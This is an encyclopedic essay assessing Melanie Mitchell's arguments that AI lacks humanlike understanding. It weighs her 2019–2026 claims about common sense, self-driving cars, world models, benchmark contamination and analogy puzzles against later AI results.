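# Melanie Mitchell's skepticism about AGI and language-model understanding, assessed against later progress

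## Common sense and meaning: what Mitchell claimed in 2019 and 2021

Melanie Mitchell is an American computer scientist who studies how people and machines form abstract concepts and draw analogies. She was teaching high-school mathematics when she read *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter's book on how intelligence can arise from parts that have none. She recalled in Quanta Magazine's *Melanie Mitchell Takes AI Research Back to Its Roots* (2021) that she got into his research group by phoning his office at ten at night. Under his supervision, she developed Copycat, a program that solved analogy puzzles about strings of letters. Mitchell received her doctorate from the University of Michigan in 1990 and is now a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, a research center for complex systems.

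Mitchell is best known outside her field for arguing that AI systems lack humanlike understanding, and that people who expect artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI with roughly the breadth of human ability) within a few years are overconfident. Most of the systems now in dispute are large language models (LLMs), neural networks that developers train to predict the next word in text, then train further to converse, follow instructions and solve problems. A reasoning model is an LLM trained further to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Researchers compare these systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items, and treat the scores as measures of some ability.

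LLMs were new when Mitchell first made these arguments. The systems she had in mind in 2019 classified images, translated sentences or played games, and each did only one task.

### The barrier of meaning

In *Artificial Intelligence*, a book for general readers, Mitchell (2019) borrowed a phrase from the mathematician Gian-Carlo Rota, who wondered in 1986 whether AI would ever "crash the barrier of meaning". The barrier is the gap between processing data and understanding the situations the data describe.

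Mitchell inferred the gap from how systems failed. A network could match people on a test and then fail on an input only slightly different from its training examples, a fault she called brittleness. Often the network had learned a shortcut, a pattern that gives right answers without the ability being tested. In one example from the book, repeated in The Christian Science Monitor's *Fears about robot overlords are (perhaps) premature* (2019), a program that seemed to detect animals in photographs had learned to detect blurred backgrounds instead.

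Mitchell argued that people avoid such traps because they have common sense, meaning a grasp of how objects move, what living things do and what other people want, and the ability to apply it to new cases by analogy. The book's chapters on language open with a test of common sense, which SuperSummary's study guide *Artificial Intelligence* retells. A man orders a hamburger, complains loudly that it has arrived burned, and storms out without paying. The story never mentions eating, but every reader knows that he didn't eat the hamburger. Mitchell thought that deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large data sets, "may be hitting a wall" when it comes to this kind of understanding.

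The weak point in the argument is the word "understanding", as Mitchell knew. In *On Crashing the Barrier of Meaning in AI*, Mitchell (2020) reported on a workshop of thirty researchers who shared her intuition but proposed no definition. Instead, they listed things that accompany understanding in people and animals, such as causal models of the world, knowledge of one's own thinking, and a body. So "AI lacks understanding" could be an explanation of why programs fail, a prediction that they will keep failing, or a claim about what understanding is. Later results can refute the prediction without refuting the claim about what understanding is.

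Mitchell's forecast held up poorly on the examples it used. In a preface to the 2025 edition, according to SuperSummary, she acknowledged that ChatGPT can answer commonsense questions about unfamiliar stories and describe complex images. She added that it also makes things up, contradicts itself about photographs and is vulnerable to adversarial input. She maintained that the basic questions about common sense and abstraction were still open.

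### What the book predicted

Mitchell closed the book with six questions and her own speculative answers, in homage to a similar section of Hofstadter's. Four of the answers are forecasts that one can check:

- On general human-level AI, she quoted the computer-vision researcher Andrej Karpathy, "We are really, really far away", and added: "That's my view too."
- On self-driving cars, full autonomy "essentially requires general AI, which likely won't be achieved anytime soon".
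- On whether a computer could be creative: "yes in principle, but it won't happen soon".
- On massive unemployment: "My guess is no, at least not anytime soon."

These forecasts are hard to score because "soon" has no date, but one does specify a year. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had bet the entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that by 2029 a program would pass a strict version of the Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by conversation. Mitchell expected Kapor to win. She had been less guarded in the *New York Times* in November 2018, where she wrote about predictions of imminent human-level AI and said she was "certain these latest forecasts will fall short as well", a line that became the title of a post on Andrew Gelman's blog (2018). That certainty is in tension with the book's remark that "we don't have a clue" about arrival dates.

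Creativity came sooner than Mitchell expected. In a July 2026 interview for Quanta Magazine, *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?*, the mathematician Steven Strogatz brought up an AI system's solution of the unit distance problem, a question left by Paul Erdős. The solution joined two parts of mathematics in a new way. "I consider that creative," she said. Her 2019 standard had been stricter, requiring a creator to be able to judge its own work. By that standard she had ruled out a music program called EMI, because its programmer chose which pieces to release. She raised the same doubt in 2026, recalling a discovery program by Douglas Lenat that produced hundreds of ideas, mostly junk, for a person to sort. She could not tell how the new system knew it was on the right path. But a model that arrives at a correct proof must have done much of that sorting itself, so her forecast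 looks wrong even by the older standard, provided that seven years counts as "soon".

Her guess about jobs has held up better, at least in the case she likes to cite. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton advised that people should stop training as radiologists. Mitchell told Strogatz that ten years later there is a shortage of them, because a job is more than a series of well-defined tasks. Radiology is only one profession, though, and so is weak evidence about the whole economy. She also mentioned that her son, a doctoral student in machine learning, fears that AI will soon do all the research in his field, and that at his age she might have worried too.

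### The Winograd schemas

The book's sharpest test of common sense was the Winograd schema, a pronoun puzzle. Athenarium's review, *Seas of ones and zeroes*, repeats the schema's best-known example: "The city council refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Here "they" means the council, but if "feared" is changed to "advocated", it means the demonstrators. Grammar doesn't settle the meaning, and Mitchell argued that readers rely on background knowledge of how society works. She quoted the AI researcher Oren Etzioni's joke that a machine that cannot tell what "it" refers to will hardly take over the world. Her last sentence invited any computer reading the book to say what "it" meant in the sentence before.

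Programs beat the Winograd schema test within a few years. Mitchell had warned in her 2020 article that the collection of schemas contained subtle statistical cues that a program could exploit. She drew on *WinoGrande* (2019), in which Sakaguchi and colleagues built a set of about 44,000 similar problems and filtered out items with such cues. The best program at the time scored 79% on this set, compared with 94% for people. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 87.5% on it in 2023. That year Kocijan and colleagues, among them the longtime AI critics Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus, published *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*. They accepted that programs had beaten the test but denied that this meant machines had acquired common sense.

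Mitchell was right about the cues, which explain some of the early scores. They don't explain the final outcome, because models kept improving on items chosen to lack them. That improvement undermined the premise that a program could not reliably resolve such pronouns without the kind of understanding she had in mind. Either the models have some of that understanding or the puzzles did not require it.

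### Four fallacies

In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) examined why people make overconfident predictions about AI and traced the overconfidence to four assumptions. Herbert Simon, for example, wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would do any work a man can do, and similar predictions have failed ever since. Readers on a machine-learning forum were harsh about the paper, according to *Review of “Why AI is Harder Than We Think”* (2021). The reviewer disagreed with much of the paper but still thought it worth reading.

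**Narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence.** Mitchell disputes this assumption, which implies that any advance on a single task brings general AI nearer. People hailed the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's quiz program Watson and OpenAI's language model GPT-3 as such advances. Mitchell answered with a comparison by the engineer Stuart Dreyfus: it was like claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon. The comparison fits Deep Blue, which led to nothing general, but it fits GPT-3 less well. GPT-3's successors use the same basic method with more data, more computing power and further training, and they converse, write software and prove theorems. Mitchell's 2025 preface makes a similar point about scaling, as a reason to think that the old questions remain. The point can equally serve as the best objection to her, because if scaling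 has brought the method this far, progress was continuous for at least part of the way. When Strogatz asked what had surprised her most, she said it was how far training on human language and images had gone: "I never would've dreamed it." She still wonders whether AI's success in mathematics, like its success in chess, will lead to nothing else.

**Easy things are easy and hard things are hard.** People assume that what is easy for them is easy for a machine. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed the reverse. Evolution refined seeing and moving over a billion years, so they feel effortless but are very hard to engineer, while deliberate reasoning is a recent addition. Mitchell's paper, published nineteen months before ChatGPT came out, gave conversation, charades and walking down a crowded sidewalk as examples of easy things that machines can't do. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Currents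 036* (2021), she said that AI could not yet handle either the conversation or the sidewalk.

Progress in physical skill has been slower, as Moravec would expect. Strogatz expects AI to overtake human mathematicians very soon, yet he said in the July 2026 interview that machines still lack "great embodiment". In 2021, Rutt described to Mitchell a test he credited to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a robot must make a cup of coffee in a random American kitchen. Mitchell's paper lists housekeeping robots among AI's overdue promises, and such a robot would have to make coffee and do much more.

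Moravec's rule tends to classify tasks as hard or easy for machines only after the results are known. Conversation was considered hard until a machine did it. The supply of training data better predicts the order in which machines master tasks. The internet holds an enormous record of what people write and almost none of what their hands feel. On that view, machines lack the data for household work, or a substitute for it, but face no deep barrier. Mitchell still uses the rule, and in July 2026 she applied it to pure mathematics, a "hard thing" that is easier for machines.

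**The lure of wishful mnemonics.** The term "wishful mnemonics" comes from a 1976 critique by the AI researcher Drew McDermott. He argued that a programmer who names a subroutine "UNDERSTAND" assumes what he should be demonstrating, and suggested calling it "G0034" to see whether anyone still believes it understands. Mitchell found the same habit in IBM's claim that Watson could "read" medical texts, and in the names of benchmarks. After programs beat the human scores on a "reading comprehension" test, newspapers reported that computers read better than people, but the test covered only a small part of what reading involves.

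Jim Rutt, the show's host, objected that loose naming is not a fallacy, and Mitchell partly agreed. A better objection is that plain names can also mislead. If a system does most of what readers do, refusing to say that it reads also assumes something without proof, yet McDermott's rule puts the whole burden of proof on those who say it does. On Mitchell's own theory, loose naming has a respectable source in analogy. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), a workshop report, records her view that analogy is central to intelligence and that calling a program's activity "reading" takes an analogy too far.

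Her complaint about benchmark names still holds. She told Strogatz about a system that scored well on questions about diagrams in scientific papers. When experimenters withheld the diagrams, it could still do the task by using associations between the wording of the questions and the answers.

**Intelligence is all in the brain.** AI researchers mostly assume that a mind is software and needs no particular body. Mitchell countered with research on embodied cognition, which finds that people build even abstract concepts out of bodily experience (a "warm" greeting, a "cold" shoulder). In her 2019 book she called the argument for embodiment "increasingly compelling". In the book and again in 2021, she also questioned scenarios of superintelligent machines because she doubted that anyone can separate general intelligence from emotions and "irrational" biases.

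All of this evidence comes from humans and other animals, so it shows one way to acquire concepts but not that it is the only way. Mitchell had already allowed in her 2020 article that the idea was controversial and needed a clearer statement, and that having a body is not enough, since robot vacuum cleaners have one. Later events favor the objection. In July 2026 Mitchell pointed Strogatz to a book by George Lakoff and Rafael Núñez, who hold that having a body is an important part of understanding mathematics. Yet the system that solved the unit distance problem had no body, and she had just called its solution creative. A defender of embodiment can reply that language models learn from text by people with bodies, and may have inherited concepts they could never have formed alone. This reply is weaker than the original claim, since it allows a machine to acquire such concepts secondhand.

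### Self-driving cars

Driving is the fullest test of Mitchell's argument, because she said in advance both what would stop the industry and what the industry would do about it. The obstacle was the long tail of situations that are each too rare to train for, but so numerous that a large fleet keeps running into them. Human drivers handle these situations with common sense. In her 2021 conversation with Strogatz, she compared a cinder block in the road, which a driver stops for, with a tumbleweed, which a driver may drive over. An engineer has to choose how certain the car must be before it brakes. If the threshold is too low, the car stops for nothing and gets hit from behind, but a higher threshold risks hitting a person, as an Uber test car did in Arizona. Mitchell opened a *Science* column in November 2023 with a Tesla that kept braking beside a billboard showing a sheriff holding up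 a stop sign.

She easily showed that others had been too optimistic. *Business Insider* had predicted ten million self-driving cars by 2020, and Elon Musk said in 2019 that Tesla would have over a million within a year. She predicted that full autonomy, the ability to drive in all circumstances (level 5 in US regulators' terms), would have to wait for general AI. In the meantime, she thought companies would most likely redefine the goal and let cars drive themselves only inside chosen areas, a practice known as geofencing.

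The industry took that course. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, announced in February 2026 that it was giving more than 400,000 driverless rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. Kusano and colleagues (2025) compared 56.7 million of Waymo's driverless miles with human crash rates in the same cities. They found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer that injured pedestrians. The researchers work for Waymo, and 56.7 million miles are too few to show much about deaths, which occur on American roads a little more than once per 100 million miles. But bias in the comparison would have to be very large to account for differences of that size.

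Robotaxis still rely on people to some extent. In *Rethinking “driverless cars”*, Marcus cited Cruise's heavy use of remote staff as evidence that true self-driving was a long way off. Cruise, a Waymo rival, has since closed its robotaxi service. Waymo's remote staff advise its cars in uncertain situations but do not steer them. In December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars sent confirmation requests faster than staff could answer them, some cars blocked intersections, and the company suspended service. This was a textbook long-tail case, and a difficult one because a single rare event affected much of the city's fleet at once.

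Mitchell was right about geofencing, and no company sells a car that can drive anywhere. But she was wrong about what a geofenced area would need. She expected areas that had "created the infrastructure" to keep the cars safe, whereas Waymo drives on ordinary streets that it has mapped, among pedestrians who have had no special training. She also wrote in the book that full autonomy requires both a way to handle the long tail and intuitive psychology, so that the car can tell who is about to jaywalk, dash for a bus or stop in a crosswalk to fix a shoe. City driving has needed much less general intelligence than that passage implied. Her claim that level 5 requires general AI is still untested, and it is a safe claim because level 5 means driving in "all circumstances", which includes nearly everything.

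### Transfer

In the same 2021 conversation, Mitchell told Strogatz she found it strange that game-playing programs could not carry their brilliance into any other domain. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had trained a program that played far better than people at Breakout, an Atari game in which a paddle knocks a ball against bricks. When experimenters moved the paddle up a few pixels, the program could not adapt. Mitchell said it had learned patterns of pixels and had no concept of a paddle or a ball.

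Strogatz read a version of the remark to Mitchell on July 23, 2026, and asked whether it was still true. She pointed out that the Atari program was built for one game, while language models are "trained on everything", so "in some sense, they don't have to transfer anything". Testing transfer requires knowing whether a problem resembles the training data, and outsiders do not know what the data contain. She granted that the models are good at combining things from different areas.

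The reply is fair as far as it goes, but it affects whether her claim can be tested. In 2021 anyone could check it by moving a paddle. If a model has seen everything, no success can count as transfer, so no result could prove the old criticism wrong. Mitchell did not go quite that far. She said "trained on everything" might describe mathematics or computer code, but clearly not everything that has to do with being human. Experimenters can still test for transfer with tasks outside the written record or problems invented after training ended.

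## Understanding: world models, exams and what test scores show

Once language models began to pass tests, critics could no longer base their argument on what machines fail to do. Mitchell began asking what a correct answer shows about the system that gave it.

### The two camps

Mitchell and David Krakauer, an evolutionary theorist and president of the Santa Fe Institute, surveyed the argument in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (2022), at about the time ChatGPT brought it to public attention. The journal *PNAS* published the article in March 2023. One camp holds that LLMs understand language, though not yet as well as people do, and cites their fluency and benchmark scores. The other holds that a system trained to predict words learns the form of language without its meaning. In this view, people know what a tickle is because they have felt one, whereas a model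 can connect the word only to other words. This camp attributes the impression that LLMs understand to the Eliza effect, the human tendency to see a mind behind any hint of humanlike language, named after a 1960s chatbot.

The article cites a 2022 survey of specialists in language processing to show how evenly researchers were split. Of 480 respondents, 51% agreed that some model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language "in some non-trivial sense", and 49% disagreed. The question was about what is possible in principle, so the result does not mean that half the field thought the models of 2022 understood language.

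Mitchell and Krakauer think that people understand through concepts, which they describe as compressed models of what causes what. Ptolemy needed many epicycles to predict the planets' motions, while Newton needed only a few laws, and human understanding tends towards Newton's kind. LLMs seemed to work instead by statistical correlation on an enormous scale. Mitchell and Krakauer suggest that AI may have produced new modes of understanding, "new species in a larger zoo of related concepts", rather than concluding that LLMs understand nothing. The statistical kind would suit problems with a great deal of recorded knowledge, and the human kind those with little data and clear causes. Krakauer answered "Yes and no" when Nautilus asked him whether GPT-4 understands, in *Does GPT-4 really understand what we're saying?* (2023).

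The proposal replaces one yes-or-no question with several that experiments might answer. But *Understanding Understanding* (2024) points out that Mitchell and Krakauer neither define understanding nor offer a way to evaluate it. They also acknowledge that any test might contain subtle correlations that let a very large model pass without humanlike understanding. If so, no test score could settle whether a model understands, and researchers would have to look inside the models.

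### World models

Mitchell reviewed what researchers had found there in two essays of February 2025. They concern world models, internal representations of how some part of the world works that a system can use for prediction and reasoning. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, she added that such a model should be compressed, should capture causes and should not take much work to use. She borrowed a scale from Jacob Andreas of MIT, who ranks models by the questions they can answer. Applied to the solar system, it runs as follows:

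- A look-up table holds fixed answers to a fixed list of questions.
- A map shows which planet is closest to the Sun, but not where the planets will be tomorrow.
- An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, shows where they will be, but not what would happen if the Sun were heavier.
- A simulator that includes gravity can answer that as well.

Mitchell thought that LLMs might have maps and something like orreries, since they can keep track of who is doing what in a story. She knew of little evidence that they had simulators.

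The best-known evidence comes from OthelloGPT, a small network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on 20 million sequences of legal Othello moves rather than on ordinary language. In Othello, players place tiles on an eight-by-eight board and flip any enemy tiles they surround. The network received only the names of moves, such as "E3", and no information about a board, colors or rules. It learned to name a legal next move almost without error. To test whether it tracked the board, the researchers trained 64 probes, one for each square. A probe is a small classifier that uses the network's internal activations to predict whether a square is black, white or empty. Simple linear probes did badly, but more powerful nonlinear ones were right about 98% of the time.

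Mitchell recalled in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* that she was not impressed at first. A powerful enough probe could work out the board itself from a stored list of moves, so its success would not show that the network had done so. She reconsidered when Neel Nanda, now at Google DeepMind, relabeled the squares as "mine" and "yours", relative to the player who had just moved. Linear probes then reached 99.5% accuracy. Nanda and his collaborators also altered the activations that encoded the board, and the network's predictions changed to fit the altered position, so it was using the representation. Mitchell and some colleagues tried to disprove the result and failed.

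In mid-2024, students in Nanda's program found that OthelloGPT computes the board state using many local rules of thumb. One neuron, for example, represents the rule that if A4 was just played and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 are now "yours". Some of the rules are unreliable and some contradict each other, but together they almost always give the right board. Mitchell compared this "bag of heuristics" to Ptolemy's epicycles. The heuristics work for the game in the training data, but she did not expect them to adapt to a ten-by-ten board. She concluded that the evidence for abstract world models in LLMs was not yet strong.

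Her opponents can reply that she has confused what a representation does with how the network computes it. OthelloGPT's representation of the board is accurate, easy to read and responsible for its moves, whatever rules produce it. A brain examined neuron by neuron might also look like a collection of local rules, and Mitchell thinks people probably use both rules of thumb and abstract models. No one can run the ten-by-ten test on OthelloGPT as it stands, because the model has no symbol for a ninth row.

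There is also evidence from models trained on ordinary text. A forum thread, *What evidence is there of LLM's containing world models?*, describes a paper in which researchers used linear probes to find longitudes, latitudes and the dates of events inside language models. In CBMM's *Language Models as World Models*, a talk at MIT, the speaker also argued from behavior that once a model can tell a long story about an imaginary world, it is hard to maintain that it only manipulates strings.

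This reply succeeds against the claim that LLMs have no world models at all, but it is weaker against Mitchell's actual complaint that their world models are brittle. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) makes the general point that the crucial question is often whether high performance will extend beyond the current test distribution. Evidence from small networks supports Mitchell here. Transformers trained on games, logic puzzles and navigation did well on the usual diagnostics, but their world models were far less coherent than they appeared, and the transformers could fail when the task changed slightly. These results may not carry over to LLMs, though, because a network trained on only one game is very different from a model trained on most of the internet.

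### The business-school exam

Mitchell also discussed brittleness when news spread that ChatGPT had passed graduate exams. In *Would Chat GPT3 Get a Wharton MBA?*, Terwiesch (2023) gave it questions from his final exam in operations management and judged that it would have earned a B or B−. One question described a seven-step iron-ore plant and asked which step limits output. Students have to calculate some of the capacities. For instance, a reactor that holds 200 tons for four hours handles 50 tons an hour, the lowest capacity of any step. ChatGPT identified the reactor as the bottleneck and explained its answer well enough for an A+. It earned another A+ for calculating how much inventory a seller of antique paintings would need.

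Mitchell took a question that ChatGPT had given an A+ answer to and changed the story but not the underlying problem. She published the result on February 9, 2023, in the post *Did ChatGPT Really Pass Graduate Level Exams?* In her 2023 *Science* column, *How do we know how smart AI systems are?*, she called ChatGPT's answer to the new version "incoherent". On The Jim Rutt Show (*Transcript of Currents 088*), she asked how much a system can understand a concept if it loses it when the setting changes.

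Another example from Terwiesch's exam supports Mitchell's case. In a question about a cranberry plant, ChatGPT calculated that the receiving station could handle 300 barrels an hour, when the correct figure is 2,812.5. It then named the dryer, which handles 600, as the slowest step. That answer is correct, but it contradicts ChatGPT's own figure for the receiving station. A grader who looked only at the final answer would have given it full marks.

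Mitchell's experiment used only one question, and ChatGPT's answers vary from one attempt to the next. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who cited it in *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, wrote that a more elaborate experiment would be valuable. One reader then gave Mitchell's reworded question to GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and reported a correct answer every time. Another reader suspected that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on such rewordings, but most of its training data dated from 2021 or earlier, before Mitchell wrote hers. If the first reader's informal test is right, Mitchell had found a fault in one model that was gone from its successor within about five weeks.

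### Four objections to test scores

Mitchell's wider case against test scores does not depend on that question. Her first objection was data contamination, which occurs when a model's training data contains test items or close variants. OpenAI had searched GPT-4's training data for exact matches with its test questions, which misses near copies. The engineer Horace He found that GPT-4 solved ten out of ten coding problems published before 2021 but none of ten published later, a gap that is hard to explain except by memorization.

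Sensitivity to wording is a separate fault, because a model may fail on a new version of a question even if the old one was not in its training data. GPT-4 had impressed Microsoft researchers with its plan for stacking a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. Mitchell gave it a similar problem with a marshmallow, a toothpick, a bowl of pudding and a full glass of water, and it proposed balancing the glass on the marshmallow. Other researchers varied tests of "theory of mind", the ability to work out what someone else believes. GPT-3 correctly inferred that a person who reads "chocolate" on a closed bag of popcorn expects chocolate. When the psychologist Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, so that the person could see the popcorn, GPT-3 answered incorrectly.

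Test scores can also reflect shortcuts, such as treating a blurred background as a sign of an animal, an example from Mitchell's 2019 book. Mitchell and Krakauer cite BERT, an early language model that came close to human scores on a test of whether statements fit an argument. The word "not" in a statement helped predict the answer. When researchers rebuilt the test without such cues, BERT did no better than chance.

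Mitchell's remaining objection would apply even to a test without these faults. An exam designed for people relies on assumptions about people, such as that candidates have not memorized thousands of books. A bar exam is useful because a person who passes can probably do other things lawyers need to do, and nobody had shown that the same is true of a model. Even the comparison with human candidates can mislead. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored around the 90th percentile on the bar exam, but *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* estimates that it scored at about the 62nd percentile among first-time takers and the 48th among those who passed.

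Mitchell has also proposed remedies. In *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (2023), Burnell, Mitchell and colleagues asked researchers to publish results for every test item and to break down scores by type of problem, since an average can hide where a system fails. In a 2026 paper she set out six principles, which she summarized for Quanta Magazine. She says researchers should watch for their own tendency to see machines as human, run control experiments, test new variations of each item, probe how a system gets its results, distinguish performance from competence, and study failures. She holds up the psychologist Oskar Pfungst as an example to follow. He investigated Clever Hans, a German horse that tapped out the answers to sums, and worked out that Hans was reading faces after finding that the horse failed when it could not see the questioner or when the questioner did not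 know the answer.

These are ordinary rules of experimental science and are hard to object to. They also apply to critics, because a single failed prompt is no better evidence than a single successful one.

### What later results show

In *Jagged Intelligence*, a June 2026 essay in The Yale Review, Mitchell argued that the old faults persist. The title is a current term for an uneven pattern of abilities, in which a system excels at some problems but fails at others that a person would consider similar. In her example, an arithmetic problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The size of the kiwis is irrelevant, so the answer is 190. Apple researchers found that every model they tested did worse when they added such details.

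Mitchell names no models in her essay. The kiwi problem comes from *GSM-Symbolic*, a study that Mirzadeh and colleagues first released in October 2024. Accuracy fell by about 65 percentage points for Phi-3-mini, one of the small open models tested, by 32 for GPT-4o, and by 17.5 for o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model and the strongest in the study. All these systems were well out of date by the time Mitchell's essay appeared, so the result, though good evidence about the models of 2024, is poor evidence about those of 2026.

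SWE-bench Verified gives Mitchell better support. AI companies long used this benchmark of real software problems to advertise their coding models. In February 2026, OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026). Models had seen some of the problems in training, as Mitchell would have predicted. But many of the tests OpenAI audited also rejected correct solutions, so the benchmark could understate a model's ability as well as overstate it.

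Contamination has become less convincing as a general explanation for high test scores. The economist Bryan Caplan gave ChatGPT a D on his midterm exam and bet that no AI would earn A's on his exams before 2029. According to Aaronson's *On overexcitable children*, GPT-4 got an A on the same exam three months later, and Caplan had made the exam public only after GPT-4's training data ended. Caplan's *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* reports that GPT-4 then scored 74 out of 90 on a newly written exam, where 50 was enough for an A. In 2026, GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 503 out of 550 on that year's science entrance exam for the University of Tokyo, 50 points above the best human applicant, according to Gizchina's *ChatGPT Just Outscored Every Human at Tokyo and Kyoto University Entrance Exams* (2026). New exams resemble old ones, so a defender of Mitchell could still argue that the models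 had trained on close variants of the questions.

That defense is harder to make for Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions from many disciplines. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety began it after Elon Musk complained to him that an earlier benchmark was at undergraduate level, according to Fortune (2025). The paper that introduced the test, *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan and colleagues, January 2025), reported a best score of 8%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Some of that rise could still reflect leaked questions, and the later model had access to tools.

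Leaks cannot explain the result in *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra and colleagues, October 2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. A typical calculation would take a world expert up to about a day. Several of the model's answers looked wrong at first because the human solutions contained errors, which it had found. A leaked answer key would have led the model to repeat those errors.

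Proofs of open problems are even stronger evidence. In September 2025, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described in *The QMA Singularity* how GPT-5 suggested the key function for a proof he was stuck on. He called the idea clever but allowed that the model might have seen something similar in training, so a skeptic could plausibly suspect that it had merely remembered the step. A year later, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open problem about how closely efficient algorithms can approximate the best solution to certain problems. Aaronson (October 2026) reported in *The Mathocalypse* that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. Later in October, an AI proof showed that quantum Yang–Mills theory, part of the physics of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined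 in four dimensions. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (November 2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, complained that it gave too little credit to the human work it builds on. Human proofs also build on earlier work, and neither AI proof was in any training set, because neither existed yet.

Shortcuts also cannot explain these proofs, because a computer checks every step of a formal proof, whereas a multiple-choice answer can be right for the wrong reason. Mitchell's example of performance without competence is a student who has memorized a textbook solution and cannot solve a variation, but a system that produces the first proof of a conjecture cannot have memorized it.

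The results don't show how the models found their answers or how far the ability extends. Mathematics doesn't involve causes, so a proof cannot show the causal understanding that Mitchell and Krakauer consider central to human thought. The physics calculations come closer to showing it, because a model that can do them can surely work out how Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were heavier. On Andreas's scale, only the simulator could answer that kind of question. The model may work out the answer by writing equations instead of picturing the planets, but physicists do the same.

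Mitchell gave her latest long account of understanding on July 23, 2026, before the autumn results. By then she had admitted that she was surprised by how far training on human data had gone, and had said that joining distant ideas in a proof was creative. When Strogatz asked what would count as evidence of understanding, she replied that understanding is probably not a single thing. A philosopher visiting her institute had distinguished 25 types. She offered a test from her own group's recent work, in which a chatbot writes a coherent short story and then often fails "in weird ways" when someone asks it questions about the story. She suggested that deep understanding might mean understanding along many such dimensions at once. This is more useful than the zoo of 2022 because it helps experimenters decide what to test and makes understanding a matter of degree, which a model can gain gradually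 as its failures disappear.

She doubted that success in mathematics would carry over to other fields. Even physics, she said, has many open-ended questions that nobody has formulated well and that have nothing like a proof. Chandra and colleagues' calculations show that the ability extends beyond pure mathematics, but they were all well defined, so they do not refute her. For the next five years, she hoped most for progress in mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's activations and weights to work out what it is doing. With that, researchers could predict what mistakes a model is likely to make.

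## Abstraction and analogy: Mitchell's experiments and the replies

Mitchell thinks people cope with new situations by forming abstract concepts and drawing analogies. She and her colleagues have tested AI systems on both abilities, using puzzles that require almost no knowledge of the world.

### Letter strings

Copycat solved the oldest kind of these puzzles. For example, if abc changes to abd, what does ijk change to? Most people answer ijl, because they see the rule as "replace the last letter with the next one in the alphabet". The answer ijd fits a more literal rule, "replace the last letter with d". Neither answer is wrong, but the researchers in this dispute counted only ijl, the more abstract answer, as correct.

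In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Webb, Holyoak and Lu gave such puzzles to GPT-3 and 57 undergraduates. In harder versions, the solver had to apply the change to a reversed string, doubled letters or numbers. GPT-3 beat the students' average and tended to fail on the same kinds of puzzle as they did. It also beat 40 students on digit matrices, three-by-three grids of numbers in which the solver uses the pattern to fill in the last cell. The researchers concluded that GPT-3 could reason by analogy although nobody had trained it to.

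But the alphabet appeared many times in GPT-3's training data, so GPT-3 might have been imitating familiar sequences. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, tried a made-up alphabet, and GPT-3 did badly. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*, created 28 alphabets by shuffling 2 to 20 letters, added two made of non-letter symbols, and supplied the new order with each puzzle. Across all the alphabets, people got 75% right, GPT-3 49%, GPT-4 45% and GPT-3.5 35%. People did about equally well on every alphabet, while the models' scores fell when letters were shuffled and fell further with symbols.

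Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* that the new puzzles also tested counting, a known weakness of language models. For example, a shuffled alphabet might have the run b f z t n j near its start and end with p d i c s e. If "b f z t" changes to "b f z n", then "p d i c" changes to "p d i s", because n comes just after t and s just after c. Webb and colleagues thought that a solver must convert each letter into its position in the list, so they tested a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. It used code on its own to look up the positions.

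GPT-4 did about as well as people when it could run code. In the version of the paper published the next year, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025) report that it got only 21.7% right without code. The model that could run code scored 22.5% when they told it not to, so the improvement came from running code. But in the 2024 version of the paper, GPT-4 with code still failed all twenty puzzles that involved repairing a faulty sequence, although sixteen of its answers fitted some simpler rule.

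Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, answered that a solver doesn't need to know that c is the 24th letter of a shuffled alphabet to see that s follows it. Their earlier study supports this, because GPT-4 could almost always name the next letter in a shuffled alphabet but still failed the analogies. The counting explanation works better for the puzzles in Webb's set that skip a letter, since the solver has to measure a gap. When Webb and colleagues asked GPT-4 how far apart two letters were, it was right only 10.8% of the time.

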